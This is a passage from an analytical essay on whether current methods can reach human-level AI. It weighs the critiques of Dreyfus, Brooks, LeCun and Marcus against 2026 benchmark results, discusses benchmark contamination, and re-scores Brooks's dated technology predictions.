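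This is less convincing than his earlier reply. As he had argued himself, a problem can be intractable in general but easy in the case that happened to come up. Evolution also had no target. Whatever behaviour it produced would have counted as the behaviour of that species, whereas Ingenia has to match human behaviour as it already exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues rightly argue that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable needs a practical procedure for finding it and a proof that the procedure will work. This point doesn't depend on their theorem. Nobody has such a procedure or proof, and Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof of inevitability. But engineers seldom have a proof that something will work before they build it, and a forecaster who says only that human-level AI is likely doesn't need one.

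## Whether current methods can reach human level

Many critics of AI think human-level machines are possible but that the people trying to build them have chosen the wrong method. They first made this complaint about programs that follow explicit rules, and now make it about LLMs, which work very differently.

### Dreyfus and symbolic AI

The first AI programs were symbolic. Programmers wrote facts as statements, along with rules for deriving new statements from them. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared such forecasts with the results. He reported that the chess program Simon wrote with two colleagues lost its last official match, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice.

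Dreyfus thought the problem was context. A chess program needs a definition of "danger", for example, but whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead, and whether capturing it would expose the attacker to checkmate. Some of these factors can't be defined without mentioning danger again, so the programmer has to settle for a crude definition or a circular one. A human player makes the idea only as precise as the next move requires. Dreyfus saw the same circularity in language, because each word's meaning depends on a context made up of other words.

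He concluded that digital computers would do well at rote association and simple formal problems such as noughts and crosses, but would have only limited success at chess. He thought they could not handle everyday language or recognise distorted patterns at all. Progress there would need "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing example, so his objection was to digital computers rather than to machine intelligence as such.

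He was right about explicit rules, at least for language, since nobody ever got good translation by writing the rules down. But he was wrong about digital computers, which now translate well by running neural networks. In an LLM, each word starts as a list of numbers, and the network adjusts every list many times based on the others. No word needs a fixed meaning before the rest have one, so the circularity never arises. Chess was also evidence against his view, but for a different reason. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion with fairly crude evaluations by examining up to 200 million positions a second.

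Some of Dreyfus's other arguments were worse. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert (1968) mocked Dreyfus's claim that a computer-controlled arm could hardly move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert considered the arm's speed a routine technical matter.

Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, put more weight on the frame problem. When something changes, a program that stores facts about the world has to work out which of them are out of date. For example, when a robot carries a tray into the garden, the cup on the tray moves too, the kitchen walls don't, and the tea gets colder. Marvin Minsky, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, proposed storing descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, with the facts that normally matter in each. Dreyfus answered that the program would need another description to recognise that it was at a birthday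 party, and yet another to recognise when to use that description.

### Brooks's robots

Brooks tried to avoid the problem by storing no description of the world. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, proposed the subsumption architecture, which controls a robot through layers that each connect sensors to motors. A higher layer can override signals in a lower one, but the lower one keeps running, and engineers never alter a layer that already works. His first robot of this kind, Allen, had three layers, which Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, describes:

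1. **Avoid obstacles.** Every sonar echo counts as a force that pushes the robot away and weakens with the square of the distance. An obstacle one metre away pushes four times as hard as one at two metres. Allen adds up the forces and moves in the resulting direction. A separate reflex stops it if something is right in front.
2. **Wander.** About every ten seconds, this layer picks a random direction and adds it to the pushes from the obstacles. The sum replaces the first layer's direction, but the stopping reflex still works.
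3. **Explore.** This layer picks a distant place and heads for it. The obstacles push Allen off course, so the layer measures how the robot has really moved and corrects the heading.

Brooks's robot Allen had no map that could go out of date when somebody moved a chair. As Brooks put it, "the world is its own best model". Another of his robots, Herbert, took empty soda cans from people's desks. The part that found a can lined the robot up with it without sending a message to the arm, and the arm started moving when it detected that the wheels had stopped. If somebody put a can in Herbert's hand, the hand closed and the arm drew back as usual.

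The method was a practical success. In *Peer Review*, Brooks says it led directly to the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, which had sold more than 30 million units. But it hasn't led to human-level intelligence. His 1986 plan had eight levels of competence, ending with reasoning about how objects behave, and Allen's layers covered the lowest three. In 1990 he still listed getting more than a dozen behaviours to work together as an unsolved problem. Dreyfus adds that these robots avoid the frame problem rather than solve it, because they respond only to fixed features of their surroundings and never have to work out what is relevant. He also reports that Cog, the humanoid robot Brooks built next, met none of its goals and ended up in a museum.

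Brooks also claimed, more generally, that an intelligent system has to get its knowledge from physical sensors and express its goals in physical action. He considered typed input and output "no longer of interest". He supported this with the history of evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago, so he inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can sense and move.

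LLMs are evidence against embodiment as a requirement, because they learned language and a good deal of mathematics from text without first learning to move. Brooks could correctly reply that people with bodies wrote the text, but this means that a machine can get much of what it needs second-hand. His suggestion that movement is the harder part has held up better.

### Three cases against LLMs

In May 2025 Brooks, in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, called LLMs "the classic con", in which a fast talker convinces people that there is more to him than there is. His argument goes roughly like this:

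1. People who use language fluently can usually reason and tell true statements from false ones.
2. LLMs use language fluently.
3. So observers assume that LLMs can reason too.
4. But LLMs can only predict which words are likely to come next.
5. So the observers are wrong.

The first three lines explain why people might overrate LLMs. But people would also believe LLMs can reason if they really could, so the conclusion depends on line 4. That line describes what an LLM produces, not how it produces it. The right continuation of "4,817 × 263 =" is 1,266,871, which may not appear in the training text. A system that reliably completed such problems correctly would have to be multiplying somehow. Developers also train LLMs further by rewarding correct answers, so "likely next words" no longer describes even the goal of their training.

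Brooks has also written that LLMs "do not reason, by any reasonable definition of reason". He rejects the reply that they reason in a different way, because he thinks it leads to bad predictions about how well the technology will work. His objection could be tested by checking whether LLMs can solve new problems in many fields, where each solution takes many steps and the answer could not have leaked. If they could, people who credit them with reasoning would be predicting better than he does.

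Yann LeCun's objection is about what LLMs learn from. In September 2026, he called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he compared their training text with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, some fifty times as much as the text used to train a large model. But children born blind take in only a small part of that and still learn to talk and reason, so the number of bytes can't be what matters most.

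His other reason is that errors build up. If each word has a small chance *e* of taking an answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* words stays on course is

> (1 − e)ⁿ

If a system gets one word in a thousand wrong and never recovers from a mistake, a thousand-word answer will stay correct only 37 per cent of the time, and a ten-thousand-word answer almost never will. If the system noticed and repaired nine errors in ten, the thousand-word figure would rise to about 90 per cent. LeCun wants machines that learn to predict how the world will respond to their actions and use those predictions to plan. If an LLM with no separate model of the world could plan long physical tasks in unfamiliar places as well as people do, that would be strong evidence against his view.

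In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks learn patterns within their examples and don't pick up the general rule. He describes a small network trained to copy binary numbers that all end in 0. A person who had seen the same examples would copy 1111 as 1111, but the network outputs 1110 because the last digit was 0 in every example. Marcus wants to combine networks with programs that handle symbols. LLMs can now copy strings they have never seen, so this example no longer applies to them, but the concern about how networks handle unfamiliar conditions still does.

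Marcus has said clearly what would change his mind. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet that AI would not be able to do at least three of five tasks by 2029: follow a film, follow a novel, cook in any kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Many researchers have shared these doubts. In the 2022 *NLP Community Metasurvey* of people who work on language processing, only 17 per cent agreed that scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in their field. Respondents had guessed that 47 per cent of their colleagues would agree. In a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in 2025, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.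 Both surveys came before the results below, and both leave open what counts as a current approach.

### Results up to late 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is close to the test needed to assess Brooks's claim. It consists of small computer games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a system's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people, and the test ends its attempt at a level after five times the human median number of actions.

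Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, uses a Standard harness to compare models from different companies. The launch score below comes from the foundation, and the others are in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026).

| Model | Score on the Standard harness |
|---|---|
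| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at the launch in March 2026) | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.71% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 65.12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.31% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.17% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on this test and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with a harness that included features its developer, OpenAI, had designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The 37-point difference comes from the software around the model. *When the harness decides success* (2026) cites an article by OpenAI, which claims in the title that two settings tripled its scores on this test.

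Scores in mathematics rose almost as steeply. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer be used to distinguish the best systems. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because by then Epoch had corrected the problems and reduced the set to 43.

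METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task they can finish. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to a system's successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form, where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

> p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

The number *h* is the system's 50 per cent time horizon, the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. The number *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a system with a 16-hour horizon will succeed at 80 per cent of four-hour tasks but only 20 per cent of 64-hour ones. Because a system fails half the tasks at its horizon, a long horizon doesn't mean people could leave it alone with a job of that length.

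METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons. To measure a system's horizon, METR needs tasks long enough for the system to fail. If a system passes nearly all the tasks, its horizon might be 20 hours or 200.

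Results are worse when nobody can define success in advance. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A run of GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. The study covered only two papers, and newer models have replaced both of the models tested, but research is closer to human work than a game with a score is.

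Tests that give an LLM control of a body bear on LeCun's objection. According to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a well-designed harness and enough computing can bring many separate tests of this kind close to saturation, but carrying skills over to other tasks and recovering from failure are still difficult. *Embodied First Exam* (November 2026) compares eight agents on tasks that include assembling IKEA furniture. GPT-6 Astra came first, solving a third of the tests in the standard setting at an average cost of $27 an attempt. That is much more than LeCun's view would suggest for a system that grew out of text prediction, though it still failed two thirds of the tests.

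### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Landgrebe and Smith reject the whole argument from test scores. They criticize SWE-bench Verified, among other tests, in which a system must fix real bugs in published software. Companies used this benchmark for years to advertise their models, and the best scores were near 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop using the benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that the solutions had been in the training data. In September Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed".

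Leaked solutions make a model look better than it is, and tests that reject correct work make it look worse. The audit found about 82 flawed problems in a set of 500, or 16 per cent. A model that failed all of them would score at most 84 per cent, so a much higher score would have been a reason for suspicion.

Landgrebe and Smith describe another sign that test questions leak into training data. Researchers hid one of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question and asked models to fill it in. Some commercial models could, which is hard to explain unless they had been trained on the question. A review of 55 studies found no method that detects such leaks reliably in all cases.

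A score can also mislead when no test questions have leaked into the training data. Landgrebe and Smith appeal to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. Suppose a company enters twenty equally good versions, and chance moves their scores up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 19 points too high.

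The usual remedy is to test systems on tasks that the developers haven't seen. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) covers eight systems with scores on both the public and the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test in the same series. All eight did worse on the hidden tasks, by 5 to 38 percentage points, although those tasks may also have been harder. Public scores therefore probably overstate what a system can do, sometimes by a lot.

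The scores in the table above come from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the rise from 0.5 to 81 per cent. FrontierMath is less secure, since OpenAI paid for much of it and has had access to many of the problems, though Epoch kept some back. Hiding the tasks also doesn't stop a company from training its model on thousands of similar games. A model that improves in this way has gained real skill, but perhaps only at games of that kind. Performance on a new type of test is better evidence of general ability than a higher score on an old one, and models have usually scored low on new types at first. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, for example, models scored 0.5 per cent on it, though they already did well on ARC-AGI-1.

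### What a rising score can show

A single genuine success refutes the claim that no computer will ever do a particular thing, as Deep Blue refuted the pessimists about chess. Landgrebe and Smith accept that flawed benchmarks don't prove general machine intelligence impossible, and say only that these flaws weaken the case for it.

A series of successes doesn't prove that the next step is possible. Dreyfus quotes his brother's joke that claiming otherwise is like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. But we know independently that no tree reaches the moon, and nobody has comparable knowledge of where LLMs stop. Several earlier guesses about their limits, such as the low expectations for research-level mathematics, proved wrong within a year or two. That should make people less confident in the next such guess, but it isn't evidence that there is no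 limit, and the failures at open-ended research could turn out to be one.

### Whether it is still the same method

The systems that earned these scores are no longer plain LLMs. Developers also train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for succeeding at tasks rather than for producing likely text, and let them run programs, search for information and try many solutions. Whether their results refute the critics depends on what each critic ruled out.

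*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes a harness called Kepler, in which the model writes its guesses about a game's rules as a small program, and the harness checks that program against what has happened so far. With Kepler, Claude Opus 5 reached 100 per cent on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. These were replays after Kepler's developers had worked on the same games, so the score can't be compared with the 30 per cent in the table. The program predicts what each action will do, so it is a model of the world, as LeCun wanted, and it is made of explicit symbols, as Marcus wanted. Both men could fairly cite this design in support of their views, though the companies could reply that an LLM wrote the program.

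Dreyfus had imagined something similar in 1965. He thought a chess player would be formidable if they picked out the interesting part of the board and let a computer count out the moves there. AlphaGo later worked in much this way, except that a neural network picked where to look.

Brooks can't use these additions in the same way. He objected that there is no reasoning behind the fluent text, but a system that forms a guess about an unfamiliar game, tests it and corrects it seems to be reasoning, unless reasoning must happen as it does in people. If it must, his claim, like Searle's, is about what goes on inside the machine rather than which jobs it can do.

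LeCun and Marcus are in a better position, but they now make the narrower claim that an LLM alone is not enough to reach human level. If a system built around an LLM reaches it with the help of search, tools and models of the world, they will have been right, but the companies' approach of building on LLMs will also have worked.

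## Brooks's dated predictions and their record

Brooks criticises LLMs as a method, but he is at least as well known for putting dates on his predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published tables of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and space travel. He promised to review them every New Year until 2050, when he will have just turned 95, so that people could hold him to them.

Brooks dated his predictions with three labels. NET 2030 means something will happen no earlier than 2030, BY 2040 means it will happen by 2040, and NIML ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date.

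Brooks dates a prediction by asking how much of the technology already exists. If nobody has shown it working in a laboratory, he considers it a very long way off, even if the physics is sound, and if there are only prototypes, he still considers it a long way off. If companies already use versions of it at scale and need only improve them, he thinks it may come fairly soon. He therefore classed electric cars as easy to build, because carmakers had a century of experience with brakes, wheels and windscreen wipers. He classed the hyperloop, a plan to send passenger capsules through sealed tubes at hundreds of miles an hour, as hard, because engineers would have to invent nearly all of it.

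He also expects people to be slow to adopt things that work. In 1996 engineers defined IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet, because the old one would run out of addresses. By the end of 2017 IPv6 carried 2 to 20 per cent of traffic, depending on the category. Brooks admits that, under his own rules, he would have expected it to be everywhere by about 2010.

Brooks gave no date for human-level AI. He wrote that we were less than 1 per cent of the way there, but added that he had made the number up. He expected "point solutions for a long, long time to come", meaning separate systems for separate jobs. This prediction has not held up well, since a single LLM can now translate, write programs and solve research-level problems in mathematics.

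### What is still open

Each January Brooks colours the dates that he can settle: green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, counted 14 green dates, one red and his first blue. In July 2026 Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, shortened the tables and settled seven more dates, some of them well in advance. That left 19 open, five of them NIML. Seven of the 19 concern AI and robots, and they cover five abilities:

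| Ability | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands, generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Very slow progress on hands with fingers (2026) |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No laboratory demonstration yet (2026) |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Would need a whole essay to explain (2018) |
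| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Much harder than most people imagine (2018) |
| A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or that understands people's existence as a six-year-old does | NIML | None |

Only the prediction about dexterous robot hands has a BY date, 2040, to which Brooks added "I hope!" In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025), he also predicted that the dexterity of robots in use would stay "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. If "dexterous" means nearly as good as a human hand, both predictions can be right only if engineers achieve this between 2036 and 2040.

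### Scoring a sample

Brooks marks his own work, so it is worth marking some of it again. These eight predictions are about AI, robots and driverless taxis:

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's score | Independent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The popular press reports that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Right | Not supported by the story he cites |
| Investors want more than "X + Deep Learning" | NET 2021 | Too pessimistic | Too vague to score |
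| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right | Right about the timing, doubtful about "beyond" |
| A conversational agent with long-term context | Demonstration NET 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic | Disputed, perhaps right |
| Demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | NET 2026 | Right | Right |
| A robot that carries packages from the van to inside the front door | In use NET 2028 | Right, called early | Probably right |
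| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Right, called early | Probably right |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | NET 2032 | Open | Disputed, probably wrong |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) counted the first of these as right because *The Economist* had run a headline about people starting to understand AI's limitations. But a story about AI's limitations doesn't say that the era of deep learning is over, and the era wasn't over, since LLMs are deep neural networks. Brooks had told a commenter in 2018 that deep learning was here to stay but that he expected the hype about it to burst. The hype grew instead, and in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) wrote that AI and robotics were at "peak popular hype".

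Brooks did better with his prediction of the "next big thing". He had said that somebody was already working on it and had published papers about it, and the paper that introduced the design behind LLMs came out in June 2017. LLMs then dominated public discussion of AI in 2023, the first year of the period he predicted. But LLMs are a form of deep learning, and he had predicted something beyond it.

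Brooks also failed to recognise large language models (LLMs) as the next big thing. In January 2021 he wrote that the "random rants" of GPT-3, an early LLM, would keep it out of any serious product. Less than two years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on a descendant of GPT-3. Even then, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*, he expected only that LLMs "may find a niche".

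The blog New Savanna (2024) quotes Brooks as saying he got the date right because "it always happens that way" and he had found the "time constants" of big things in AI. By January 2026 he said he had been lucky with the date. Luck is the better explanation, because one success is not enough to establish a time constant.

Brooks may have been too hard on himself about conversational agents. He says an LLM has no memory it can update, apart from the text it is working on, and would need a separate mechanism for remembering. But his prediction didn't say how the agent should carry long-term context, and by 2025 ChatGPT could save notes about a user and draw on earlier conversations. He now also wants the agent to talk as if it understands people's emotions and expectations, which he hadn't asked for in 2018. However, his prediction did require an agent that doesn't easily fall into recognisable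 patterns, and many readers think they can recognise a chatbot's prose.

### The driverless taxi dispute

Brooks's most important prediction for his record is that driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off would arrive no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo, Google's self-driving taxi company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He introduced a category called "hemming and hawing" rather than colour the prediction red. The category covers cases where something seems to have happened early but companies haven't delivered what they promised. Waymo's cars call on remote staff when they get stuck, and Brooks doesn't count that as driverless.

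Brooks wrote in January 2019 that a truly driverless taxi must have nobody operating it, even remotely, so he didn't invent this requirement later to rescue the prediction. The human help also matters in practice. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent staff requests for confirmation before proceeding. The staff couldn't keep up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks also reports that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house, so passengers don't have a completely free choice of where to get in and out.

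But he doesn't apply the requirement consistently. For the prediction about 50 cities, he agreed in July 2026 to count services with remote helpers, because "the world has changed out from under me". This didn't threaten the prediction, since Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Someone who rides across San Francisco in a car with no driver would probably say that his NET 2032 prediction was wrong. Under the rule he accepted for the 50 cities, it would be wrong by about eight years, unless the restrictions on pick-up and drop-off disqualify the San Francisco service.

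Even Brooks has found it hard to tell which services are driverless. In January 2023 he described rides with Waymo's rival Cruise as "truly driverless", but a year later he withdrew that description because Cruise had admitted that people intervened. His tables also have a small discrepancy in the date for the first driverless taxi service, which was NET 2022 in 2018 but is NET 2021 in the scorecards from 2023 onwards, although he says he has never changed that text. He would be right with either date, because by his own standards no service qualified before 2022.

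### What a correct "no earlier than" can show

A NET 2026 prediction is right if the event happens in 2026 or later, or never happens. A BY 2026 prediction is right if the event happens by the end of 2026. If something is impossible, every NET prediction about it will therefore be right and every BY prediction wrong.

Suppose three people disagree about when somebody will demonstrate a robot that can get around any home. One gives it a 20 per cent chance each year, another a 2 per cent chance, and the third thinks it impossible. Their chances of eight years passing without a demonstration are

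> 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17, 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85, and 1

Eight years without human-level AI favour the view that it is impossible over the optimist's view by about six to one. They favour "impossible" over "possible but slow" by less than 1.2 to one, which is very weak evidence. Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that human-level AI is impossible, could have made all of Brooks's "no earlier than" (NET) predictions about robots and scored just as well.

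A correct NET date doesn't show how slow progress will be either. Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30 per cent of US sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was less than 8.5 per cent, so he was right, but he now calls the date "probably wildly optimistic". He also says his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots are "in real danger" because nobody has demonstrated one. A NET prediction can't be wrong because something arrives late, so he seems to treat these dates partly as estimates of when things will arrive. Judged as estimates, many have been too early, and he says he has been a little too optimistic overall.

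The number of green dates also makes his record look stronger than it is. If driverless taxis are late in the first city, they will probably be late in the tenth and the fiftieth too, so one delay can make several predictions come true. Because he gives no probabilities, nobody can check whether the predictions he was most confident in came true most often.

His record does show that he judged the near future better than many people who expected fast progress. He keeps a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true. This is good evidence against expecting a robot product soon because a company has promised one. To learn whether dexterous hands are slow to develop or impossible, we would need to see whether they arrive, and Brooks has given only one date by which he says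 they will, 2040.

### Why he expects long delays

A few months before the 2018 predictions, Brooks listed seven mistakes that he thinks people make about the future of AI. In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, he argues that they:

1. Overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The US military began launching GPS satellites in 1978 to guide munitions and first used them for this in 1991. Nobody had planned for runners to wear GPS on their wrists.
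2. Treat imagined technology as magic. If it has no known limits, no argument can refute claims about it.
3. See a machine do one task and assume that it has the wider competence of a person who can do it.
4. Use words such as "learning" for very different things, so that progress in one sounds like progress in all. Marvin Minsky called these "suitcase words".
5. Expect exponential growth to continue.
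6. Picture the future as Hollywood does, with one new invention in an otherwise unchanged world.
7. Underestimate how long deployment takes. New factories still use a type of controller introduced in 1968, which engineers program as if it were a set of electrical relays.

These are good reasons to distrust somebody else's early date, but they don't support any particular late one. Brooks's examples of exponential growth show that it ends, but not when it will end. One is the iPod. The storage that $400 could buy grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the top iPhone had 256. Growth stopped because people could already carry all their music. His other example, Moore's law about the number of components on a chip, held for about fifty years by his account.

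To illustrate the third mistake, Brooks wrote that a program that could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee, or whether a three-month-old can play. This was true of the programs he described in 2017, but chatbots could answer such questions about five years later, so the example would have badly misled anyone who used it to predict the next decade.

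In the same essay, Brooks is more doubtful that human-level AI is possible than he is in his argument that people are machines. He used "artificial general intelligence" to mean independent agents that operate much like beings in the world, and wrote, "We have no idea whether it can even exist." He added that he would like it to.

Brooks gave a more specific reason for predicting distant dates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026). New research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Hype can spread in a year, as when "AI agents" went from appearing in none of the AI advertisements on San Francisco's buses to nearly all of them. Deployment at scale takes twenty years or more for software and longer for hardware. Reshaping the world's economy takes more than fifty years of deployment. Brooks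 thinks people go wrong by confusing these time scales. For instance, researchers may find a major improvement every six months after a breakthrough, leading onlookers to expect businesses to change just as fast.

Only Brooks's research time scale affects when the first human-level machine will exist, because the others are about what happens after something works. It gives a late date only if the necessary idea is still missing. If the 2017 design behind LLMs turned out to be the main idea needed, ten to twenty years of research would put the first such machine between 2027 and 2037. Brooks would deny that this design is the main idea needed, but his time scales don't support that claim, which is about method.

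### Does software take twenty years to spread?

Brooks's main evidence is Linux, a free operating system that programmers began developing in 1991 and Microsoft adopted in 2012. But Microsoft was Linux's great rival, so its adoption is a very late endpoint for measuring how long Linux took to spread. By 2012, Linux already ran much of the web and, inside Android, hundreds of millions of phones.

ChatGPT spread much faster. OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022 and reported 100 million weekly users a year later and 800 million, about a tenth of the world's population, in October 2025. The twenty-year rule is wrong as a claim about individual users. Brooks had already explained this kind of exception well in 2018, when he told a commenter that new phones spread easily because people could use them alongside what they already had. ChatGPT likewise needed only a web browser, and people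 could try it without giving anything up.

His rule does better for firms, which his reasoning is about, since he says businesses don't want to re-engineer themselves around new software. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, under 4 per cent of firms reported using AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and about 9 per cent did in mid-2025. The bureau has since asked a broader question, which gives a higher share but still a minority. If the share kept rising by as many percentage points a year as it did in 2023–25, half of firms would use AI by the late 2030s, some fifteen years after ChatGPT's release. If it instead grew by the same percentage each year, half would use AI by about 2028. The survey also sets a low bar for adoption, because a firm can report using AI without having reorganised anything.

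Brooks says that he also did not foresee one hardware development, the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. SpaceX had launched it 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, a growth rate of about 38 per cent a year. But that growth depended on a rocket that already worked, and he has no comparable starting point for a robot that helps elderly people out of bed.

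### Whether AI could speed up its own development

All these time scales come from technologies that people developed without much help from the technology itself. If AI systems can do AI research, each generation could help build the next one sooner, and the past would be a poor guide to how long the remaining steps will take.

Brooks has answered a similar objection, though not exactly this one, in his essay on time scales. A reader suggested that technology cycles were getting shorter, and that generative AI might need ten years where earlier inventions needed twenty to fifty. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, and that people had made it about every other example in his essay too.

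That is a fair warning about adoption, because people have often made the mistake. It is a weaker reply to the objection about research, because it doesn't explain why the feedback would fail. Someone who always gives this answer will usually be right but will miss every real exception, such as ChatGPT for individual users.

He has better replies. Computers have helped engineers design faster computers for decades, yet the time needed to double the number of components on a chip grew from one year to more than two. The tools improved, but the remaining problems got harder, and progress speeds up only if the tools improve faster than the difficulty grows.

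Speeding up part of the work also has a limited effect. Suppose AI does half of a research project ten times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would be only twice as fast. For a much larger speedup, AI would have to take over nearly everything, including choosing the approach and judging the results. The agents in the 2026 test on two unpublished papers fell short of that.

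If systems learn to handle those parts, Brooks's ten to twenty years for a research idea could shrink considerably. His deployment dates would change less, because a company with a perfect design for a home robot would still have to build factories, test the robot around real children and staircases, and persuade families to buy it.

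## Why humanoid robots are a harder case

A machine could do every desk job and still be unable to make a bed. Robots lack much of what let LLMs improve so quickly. LLMs learn from text that people had already written, and a program can attempt a proof a million times overnight at little cost. A robot has to practise in real time, and someone has to clean up after its failed attempts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about.

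Companies are nevertheless investing heavily in humanoid robots. Tesla is mothballing some of its car models to make way for a humanoid called Optimus, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Companies hope that a human-shaped robot could take over manual jobs without anyone rearranging the workplace. Brooks, who has built humanoids since 1992, calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect this within decades.

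### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), argues roughly as follows:

1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, photographs and text because engineers had first put the data into a suitable form.
2. They could do this because people already had ways to record and transmit sound, pictures and words.
3. Nobody has a comparable way to record, transmit and replay touch.
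4. Human dexterity depends on touch.
5. Companies such as Figure and Tesla train their humanoids on video, which leaves touch out.
6. Therefore those robots won't learn human dexterity.

For line 4 he cites research on the hand. Its hairless skin has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons add a sense of how hard the hand is pushing. In one filmed experiment, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled and dropped matches and took four times as long.

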